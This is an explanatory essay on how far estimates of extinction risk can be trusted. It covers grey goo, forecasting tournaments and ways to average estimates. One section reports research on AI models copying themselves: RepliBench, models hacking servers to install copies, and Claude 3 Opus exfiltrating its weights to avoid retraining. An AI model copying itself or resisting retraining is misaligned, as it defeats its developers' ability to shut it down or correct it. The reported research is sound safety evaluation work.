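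The tightest limit in Freitas's analysis is waste heat. He assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules (MJ), several times what burning a kilogram of wood gives off. The last doubling would release the most heat, because it converts half of all living matter. If that doubling happened too fast, the heat would boil or burn the living matter the machines are built from. The table shows the shortest time the last doubling could take for a given rise in the world's average surface temperature. The last column uses the lowest heat output that Drexler thought possible in theory.

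| Temperature rise | At 100 MJ per kg | At 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The first row contains Freitas's best-known result, that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the living world if they warmed it by only 4°C. Faster replicators would be hotter and easier for satellites to detect. But the result depends heavily on how efficient the machines are. Freitas knew of no design that came close to the efficiency in the last column, and thought that machines able to digest every kind of living thing would probably be inefficient.

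The heat limit also protects people less than it protects the living world as a whole. Humanity weighs around 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-thousandth of Freitas's figure for all living matter, so machines designed to kill people could stop multiplying long before they warmed the planet. Freitas treated this as a harder case, in which an attacker's machines multiply quietly and then switch to destruction. Finding them would require searching for the machines themselves, even inside living cells.

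He also described "grey dust", machines that float in the air, run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from atmospheric gases. They could block out the sun in about two days. Satellites and other sunlight sensors would first detect them when they blocked about 1% of sunlight, three and a half hours before total darkness. Better dust monitors might give earlier warning. Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, doubted that anyone could make such a machine, because it would have to consist entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Most of the larger designs at the time also needed other elements.

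Freitas was optimistic partly because he assumed that defenders would have equally advanced technology. Against grey dust, he imagined a million launch sites, each releasing 88 kg of tiny robots with nets to sweep the air clean. Early detection would be of little use without a defence of this kind. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Joy, a prominent critic of nanotechnology, complained about the idea of such a shield. The book replies that banning the research would fail and mainly slow down the responsible groups who might develop defences.

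### Accident or design

By 2004 Drexler had become much less worried about accidents. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that runaway replication could come only from deliberate and difficult engineering. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that factories could make products out of molecules more simply and efficiently without self-replicating machines. He thought the fear of grey goo had distracted people from more serious issues.

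A factory can supply a self-replicating machine with purified ingredients, power and instructions. To survive in a forest, the machine would have to find and digest many kinds of food, carry its own instructions and cope with changing weather. An ordinary manufacturer would have no reason to include these abilities, because they would add cost without benefiting the factory's owner. A malfunction is therefore unlikely to turn a factory machine into one that can live in the wild.

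This is a good argument that accidents are unlikely, and Freitas had reached the same view four years earlier. But it doesn't apply to governments or groups that want a weapon. Experiments that try to evolve artificial life could also produce abilities that nobody designed, and Freitas wanted an immediate international ban on such experiments if they use physical machines.

### What the 2008 figures rested on

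The people who answered the 2008 survey at Oxford also thought deliberate use was the greater danger. Sandberg and Bostrom reported these median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The same group's estimate for extinction from nuclear war was 1%, compared with 5% for molecular weapons, although only nuclear weapons existed. The survey report doesn't include the respondents' reasoning, so readers can't tell which weapons they had in mind or when they expected them. The question didn't mention self-replication, so someone could have answered 5% while thinking of cheap mass-produced drones or poisons.

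Bostrom (2009) argued in general terms that molecular nanotechnology might allow people to create weapons far more powerful than hydrogen bombs. That is a reason to study the possibility, but it gives no way to choose between estimates of 5% and 0.05%. The 2022 forecasting tournament had no question about extinction from nanotechnology, so it provides no newer figure for comparison.

### AI models that copy themselves

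Copying an AI model is much easier than copying a physical machine, because a model is a set of files. To run, it needs its weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), some supporting software and a computer with powerful enough chips.

In 2024 METR described a threat it called "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. That year Xudong Pan and colleagues showed that a model could copy its own files and start a new instance. In later tests by the same group, a fairly small model copied itself to a second computer in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had already given it access to that computer.

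The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in 2025, split self-replication into four parts: getting resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing them elsewhere and staying in operation. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But a model that can do each part separately may fail when it has to do them all in sequence. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether copies could persist in different computing environments and found significant obstacles, including models losing track of earlier information and making poor decisions when several had to work together.

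Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. The last column counts a refusal as a failure.

| Model | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
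| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a different model. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, copied itself. In another test, a single instruction led it to spread through a chain of four computers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

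The servers were much easier targets than most real ones, because each had one simple weakness and no further defences. The researchers gave the models the server's address, though the models had to find the weakness themselves. A copy also needs a server with suitable chips, which only a small share of servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding servers that are both suitable and easy to break into is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but they didn't test this. On the other hand, they made little effort to improve the models' performance, and developers have released stronger models since.

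Exponential growth can mislead here too, because the copies would run out of suitable servers, probably within the first day. Each copy took between 30 minutes and an hour, and companies typically need about ten days to notice an intruder, but doubling every hour for ten days would produce more copies than there are atoms in the Earth.

All these tests measured whether models can copy themselves when told to. There is less evidence on whether they would try without being told. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials after reading that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. In another study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a group of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. But the UK institute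 saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### What copying adds to the risk

Copying is dangerous mainly because it makes a rogue system harder to shut down. People can stop a system running in one data centre by cutting the power, but if it had spread, they would have to find every copy. Copies could also work in parallel, so a system that could do one person's job could do a thousand people's if it had enough computers.

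Copying doesn't give a system a new way to kill anyone. A thousand copies of a model that can't design a pathogen may still be unable to design one. Spreading to more data centres also wouldn't meet RAND's requirement that an AI keep running without human maintainers.

Exact copies can't evolve either. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that natural selection needs inherited differences, and a copied file has none. To produce them, he used tiny language models that reproduced by von Neumann's method. Each model wrote out a program that trained its successor on the program's own text. In the first generation, 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies and the other six had errors that stopped them from reproducing. Selection did improve later versions of these models. But passing on everything a large model has learned by training a successor is still too expensive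 to be practical. Copied models could still change in other ways, for instance by writing better tools for themselves.

Hintze expects that a large current model spreading secretly would be easy to detect because it would need so much computing power. Air and colleagues think copies could be hard to spot because companies move large models around all the time. Both can be right, since Hintze is discussing large models, while Air and colleagues' smallest successful models need only one data-centre chip. At present, the models that could hide most easily are also the least able to threaten humanity, but this may change because smaller models are improving quickly.

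Self-copying AI is one way people could lose control of AI, not a separate hazard. A forecaster who has already included it in an estimate of extinction risk from AI would count it twice by adding it separately.

### The case for refusing a number

Researchers can study burned cities to learn about nuclear winter and past warm periods to learn about climate change, but they have nothing comparable for molecular replicators. Nobody has built one whose performance could be measured, and nobody has a complete design, so Freitas had to assume the machine's size, speed and efficiency before he could calculate what it would do. Changing one of those assumptions changed his result from 19 months to 14 hours. There is also no base rate for escapes, because no similar machine has ever had the chance to escape.

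Chemists disagree about whether self-replicating nanomachines are possible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize in chemistry, argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied, in an exchange reproduced in *Drexler Smalley Debate*, that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive *molecules* in position and let them react. Szabo argued in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that replicators that can live on many things tend to be slow, as lichens are, and that there may be no diamond-like structure that can copy itself.

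Even if Drexler is right about the physics, we still don't know when anyone will build the machine. The economist Robin Hanson noted in *My Critique Of Drexler* that Drexler's conclusions are consistent with technology advancing at its current rate for a few more centuries before reaching these limits, or with progress slowing tenfold and taking millennia. In either case, the chance of extinction from molecular machines by 2100 could be close to zero.

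Two people could put the risk at 5% and 0.001% without disagreeing about anything an experiment could soon settle. Publishing either number could do harm, because other people will put it in a table beside nuclear war and treat the two as equally well founded. The Stern Review's 0.1% was an assumption, but it has since been cited as an estimate.

### What a range can rest on

But declining to estimate the risk from self-replicating machines doesn't make it zero, and leaving it out of a total treats it as if it were. A government deciding whether to pay for monitoring also has to judge whether the risk is large enough to matter.

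Splitting the question into steps shows what different answers would require. All the inputs in this table are invented:

| Step, by 2100 | Low | High | One way to get 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can build a replicator that survives outdoors | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| Someone then releases one, by mistake or on purpose | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| It kills everyone | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| **Product** | **0.0001%** | **0.5%** | **5%** |

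The low and high products differ by a factor of 5,000, which is too wide a range to rank this hazard against nuclear war. But the table shows how much someone has to believe to defend the 2008 figure as an estimate for replicators. Existing arguments also apply to particular rows. Phoenix and Drexler's argument is a reason to lower the chance of an accidental release. Freitas's heat limit lowers the chance that everyone dies, but only if the machines have to consume the living world to kill people.

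Laboratory progress would change the first row. Building a machine that makes all its own parts from simple chemicals would be a milestone, and building one that copies itself from those chemicals would be a bigger one. Getting it to survive outdoors would be a further large step. No one has done any of this with the kind of machine Drexler described, so the sceptics are right that a precise figure for grey goo would have almost no basis. Hanson's estimate of centuries also assumes steady progress, and AI that speeds up research could shorten that time.

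*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that the dispute over molecular machines matters less than it seems, because larger replicators, or hybrids of machines and living things, could have similar effects. They would multiply more slowly, but an AI that had them could do without human industry. One example is a group of robot factories that could mine, generate power, and make chips and more robots without people. If the group doubled in size every year, it would be about a thousand times as large after ten years.

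The "too speculative" argument is weaker for these factories than for molecular machines. Mines, power stations and chip factories already exist, and researchers can measure how much of the work in them still needs people. That share also matters for estimating the risk of extinction from AI, because human maintenance is one of the main protections RAND identified. Nobody can yet say when the share will reach zero, but a forecaster can start from real data and check the forecast every year.

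The argument that self-replication is too speculative to estimate is weakest for software. Self-copying models exist, and researchers know the steps involved and have measured success rates over several generations of models. Forecasters could reasonably estimate the chance that, by 2030, a model will keep copies of itself running for a month against its developer's wishes, and they would find out whether they were right. The sceptics' objection still applies to what happens after that, because no replication test measures whether the copies could defeat humanity or would try to.

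## How far can estimates of an unprecedented event be trusted?

No one would survive to check a correct forecast of human extinction, but the people who make such forecasts also predict ordinary events. The best test of these forecasters so far comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

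Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Superforecasters and experts both beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score matched that of a participant in the bottom 3%. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that someone can forecast extinction, because anyone who always predicts survival will be right every time unless extinction occurs.

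Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

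Participants' accuracy on 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on extinction. Some of their extinction estimates could still be better than others. Predicting the price of hydrogen two years ahead may take different skills from judging whether machines could kill everyone in 2080, and there were too few questions to detect a modest link.

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% rested partly on doubt that very capable AI systems would arrive in time. The AI results surprised them, which is a reason to raise the estimate, but perhaps not by much, since their median was only 1% even when they assumed such systems by 2070.

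The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### How the question shapes the answer

The tournament's organisers also asked college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, they first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", and the median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

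The answer format and the examples changed together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. People who think in percentages rarely go below 1%, which may push their answers up. The examples of very rare events may have pulled the answers down. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking for odds after common examples, such as rolling a five with a die, and for percentages after rare ones.

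Specialists and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, because the specialists had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters use probabilities all the time. But the public's answers on AI changed 600,000-fold, and an effect a thousand times smaller would still reduce the experts' estimate from 3% to 1 in 20,000.

Multiple-choice questions have also produced different answers. The graduates' estimates put the risk from nuclear war and from AI at 2% each. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked a different public sample in 2023 to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

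### Which average to use

The highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction risk in the tournament was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. When estimates differ this much, the combined result depends heavily on the type of average. The table combines all participants' nonzero forecasts, after converting each to a yearly risk.

| | AI | Nuclear war | Natural hazards except disease |
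|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12% | 0.021% | 0.0084% |
| Median | 0.013% | 0.0013% | 0.000064% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.00094% | 0.000047% |

AI ranks first and natural hazards last on every row, but the estimates themselves are much less stable than this order. The mean for natural hazards is about 130 times the median. A few very high answers account for most of each mean, whereas the median is the same whether the highest answer is 5% or 95%.

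Natural hazards are also the only column that we can check against independent evidence. Humanity's long survival almost rules out an annual risk above 1 in 14,000, so the mean estimate, about 1 in 12,000 a year, is almost certainly too high. The median, about 1 in 1.6 million, easily fits the fossil record. This shows how far a few extreme answers can distort a mean, though it doesn't prove that the mean for AI is also too high.

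There is still a good argument for using the arithmetic mean in some cases. If you think two explanations are equally likely to be right, and one implies a 10% risk and the other 0.01%, your estimate should be about 5%, because there is an even chance that you face the 10% risk. The geometric mean, about 0.3%, would understate the risk by a factor of about 16.

Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but preferred to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That describes the uncertainty better than a single number, but anyone deciding whether to accept the risk also has to consider the less likely worlds where it is much higher.

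On the resolved tournament questions, the median forecast beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation. But combining forecasts only cancels errors that differ from person to person, so if everyone has missed the same thing, the median will miss it too.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

An expert's estimate of a very small risk usually assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to drop that assumption. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

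P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so cutting the report's estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

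A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may even be too low an estimate. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 medical papers, but one statistical model suggests they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Ord and colleagues sort the possible errors into theory, model and calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of the time left out radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside and hadn't yet been discovered. The designers of a 1954 American hydrogen bomb understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another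 expected metric ones.

Physicists made the same kind of mistake in a 1999 study that put the chance of a new particle collider in New York State destroying the Earth by creating "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there was a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed that the argument ignored a selection effect, since nobody would be here to observe an Earth that had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion.

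*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist once gave a probability below 10^-40 that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Hardly any argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong tends to raise very low estimates of risk, because an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. The same correction tends to lower estimates near certainty. If an argument implies a 95% chance of extinction from AI, but there is a 20% chance that it is wrong and only a 5% risk in that case, the total is 77%. For estimates in between, such as 5%, the correction could go in either direction.

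A second argument for a conclusion makes it more reliable if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Two independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, have a 1 in a million chance of both being wrong. The case that people would survive a nuclear winter gains some reliability this way, because it rests partly on doubts about the soot predictions and partly on food supplies in the Southern Hemisphere.

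### An estimate of 6 in a trillion

The forum writer Vasco Grilo put the yearly chance of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. Grilo tried to allow for model error by assuming a one-in-a-million chance that everyone would die if a war left the world short of food. Other forum users objected that the result still implied far too much confidence.

Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the century is about 1 in 100,000 a year. If Grilo gave that figure a weight of just 1%, it would add 1 in 10 million a year, about 17,000 times Grilo's estimate. Ord's figure also covers collapse without recovery, but even if extinction made up only a hundredth of it, the addition would be about 170 times Grilo's estimate.

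Grilo replied that a model's weight should depend partly on what it predicts, and that past wars make a high risk of extinction implausible. A curve fitted to the deadliest years of war between 1400 and 2000 gave a yearly extinction risk below one in a billion. Grilo compared the objection to insisting that a baby has a one-in-a-million chance of growing tall enough to reach the sun, just because our species is less than a million years old.

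The comparison with human height is weaker than it looks. We know that nobody will grow that tall because of what we know about bones, food and air. The nuclear estimate relies mostly on a curve fitted to past wars, none of which included an exchange of thermonuclear weapons.

As a credence, 6 in a trillion is too low. Keeping the total near that figure means giving Ord's estimate a weight of less than one in a million, while climate scientists still disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce. Grilo is right that nobody has to give 1% weight to every frightening number, and the formula doesn't show that Ord is right. We also can't use it to work out how much too low 6 in a trillion is, because the chance of extinction if the argument is wrong is itself a guess.

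### The case against using AI probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates of extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, but they think none of the three can justify these estimates.

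Astronomers can assess the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to larger ones, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global disaster. We have no comparable record or theory for AI. Past extinctions and industrial revolutions are little help in predicting whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

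Narayanan and Kapoor show why a track record doesn't help by imagining two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be confident which forecaster was better.

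Those enormous numbers depend on the mix of questions. A test made up only of very unlikely events would expose the second forecaster with far fewer questions. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, the probability that none would happen is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so researchers could detect a habit of never going below 1% with a few hundred well-chosen questions. Telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million would take around 30,000 questions, and even then, skill at judging rare earthquakes might not carry over to AI.

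Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a state needs more than a guess to justify restricting people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models. For that reason they discuss only why estimates might be too high, not why they might be too low. That may be a fair way to assign the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

One reader replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. The essay's claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to rely on rough and contested probabilities. It compares this to the position of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, when there were no large trials to draw on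 either and doing nothing was also a choice.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, adds that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only in vaguer words such as "negligible". According to Harvard Kennedy School, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run the 2022 tournament, points out that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. President Biden used that phrase about a Russian invasion of Ukraine on 28 January 2022. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast was 45% that day, up from 34% in mid-December, and reached 70% two weeks before the invasion.

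Numbers also let other people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent, which is hard to do with phrases like "very unlikely". Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk already contributes 1 in 100,000 to the total, ten times the sceptic's stated estimate.

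Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that a figure such as 10% can't by itself justify a costly law, but they don't show that officials can avoid judging how likely the danger is. They themselves accept forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs.

### Are the estimates inflated?

The philosopher David Thorstad, whose own estimate of the risk from AI is 0.00002%, argues in a series of posts that existential risk estimates are sometimes orders of magnitude too high and rest on very little evidence. Thorstad also describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which concern moves towards the hazards that are hardest to study.

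Research has made some risks look smaller than they once did, as astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids and climate scientists have narrowed the range of climate sensitivity. But it can also reveal new dangers. Governments had owned nuclear weapons for almost four decades before scientists realised that smoke from burning cities might cause a worldwide famine.

Estimates could also be too high even if no one is biased. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the optimizer's curse to these estimates. When people rank options using uncertain estimates, those at the top tend to be the ones with the largest errors in their favour.

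Suppose ten hazards each have a true risk of 1 in 10,000, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%, so the top-ranked hazard will almost always look ten times as dangerous as it is. If researchers understand one of the ten much less well, and its estimate is equally likely to be off by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, that hazard will rank first half the time, with an apparent risk of 10%, and last the other half.

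The tournament results fit this only partly. Excluding zeros and the most extreme 5% of forecasts at each end, the highest forecast for AI was about 490,000 times the lowest, compared with 5,800 times for nuclear war. AI had both the widest disagreement and the highest median, as expected from the curse. But natural hazards had the second-widest disagreement (66,000 times) and the lowest median. People also had a reason to put AI first that was unrelated to chance errors, which is that an AI system could pursue survivors.

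The usual correction for the curse is to adjust each estimate towards a sensible starting guess, adjusting most where the evidence is weakest. For AI, this mostly shifts the disagreement to which starting guess to use. Starting from the record of past technologies gives a very low probability, while starting from what humans did to other large animals gives a higher one.

### Better methods

Tonn and Stiefel (2013) found that no existing estimate of the risk of human extinction used a rigorous method suited to the question. Seven years later, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods:

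| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models based on past data | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
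| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Giving better forecasters more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert panels | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Bayesian networks are like fault trees, but they can also represent causes that influence one another. Nobody had used one to study existential risk directly. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion.

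A calculation isn't necessarily more reliable than an opinion. Beard and colleagues describe two research teams that used the same simple model to estimate the chance that influenza experiments would cause a pandemic. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million because they chose different inputs.

Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured panels. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions anonymously and read a summary of everyone's reasons. Those with extreme answers have to defend them before everyone can revise. Careful interviewing can also help. When David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to dismiss the idea. All but one accepted that it could happen after he asked what would make it impossible and what such a disease would have to be like.

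Seth Baum, who also worked on the models of nuclear war, answered that the easiest methods generally give the worst results, so better estimates will take more time and money. He added that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability, and that analysts should begin with the decision. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, their reply, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted the trade-off between ease and quality but thought the field could easily improve on both. Stating how uncertain you are, for example, takes almost no time or money. They thought the main reason people don't do it is fear of looking less credible.

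### Deciding without a single number

One alternative is to report a probability range and rate the evidence for it. The IPCC uses separate terms for the two. "Likely" describes a probability, while "high confidence" describes the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement. In that style, extinction from nuclear war might be "exceptionally unlikely, with medium confidence". For AI, many researchers could probably agree on "low confidence" without agreeing on the probability.

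Ranking risks takes less evidence than estimating their probabilities. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* distinguishes calibration, which is whether the numbers are right, from discrimination, which is whether they come in the right order. The order of AI, nuclear war and natural hazards in the tournament stayed the same with every type of average. But a government can't use a ranking alone to decide how much to spend.

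Often the government doesn't need an exact estimate for that either, because it can work out how large the risk would have to be for a policy to be worthwhile. Suppose it will pay $1 million to save a life, and a programme would cut the risk of extinction from AI this century by a tenth. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the programme is worth its cost if

risk > cost / (0.1 × 8 billion × $1 million)

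For a programme costing $10 billion, the threshold is 1 in 80,000. The superforecasters (0.38%), the tournament's AI experts (3%) and Ord (10%) would all support it, even though their estimates differ 26-fold, but Thorstad would not. For a programme costing $10 trillion, as a long worldwide halt to AI development might, the threshold is 1.25%, and the superforecasters would no longer support it. More research on the probability is therefore much more useful for the second decision than for the first. The assumption that the programme would cut the risk by a tenth is also a guess. If it cut the risk by only a thousandth, both thresholds would be 100 times as high, and the expensive programme could never pay for itself on this measure because its threshold would be 125%.

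An estimate also applies only under the conditions it assumes. Someone may put the risk at 1% because they expect governments to regulate AI well. That 1% cannot be used to argue that regulation is unnecessary, because their estimate would be higher without regulation.

A high estimate doesn't always strengthen the case for prevention. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people who calculate the value of reducing existential risk often forget that later dangers will remain. If every century carries the same risk r, humanity can expect to survive another (1 − r)/r centuries, which is 4 if the risk is 20% and 99 if it is 1%. Eliminating this century's risk adds one century in both cases.

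The result changes if the danger is temporary, because humanity could last for a very long time if it survives this century. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that the future could contain so many people that reducing the risk would still matter enormously even if its value were a hundredth of the usual figure. But that reply multiplies a small probability by a vast number of lives, so the answer is very sensitive to guesses. *Democratising Risk* objects to this kind of expected-value reasoning under uncertainty and describes it as out of step with good practice in climate science and disaster planning.

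People face deep uncertainty when they can't agree on a model or its probabilities. They can still look for policies that work reasonably well across the whole range of possibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would help even if the risk from AI is negligible. The reader who challenged them pointed out that the measures should also be good enough if the risk is high.

Governments could meet both conditions by agreeing in advance on what would make them act. They might commit to stop training more capable models if tests showed that AI systems could keep copies of themselves running against their developers' wishes. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and someone who puts it at 10% could both accept that rule, because the sceptic would expect it never to take effect.
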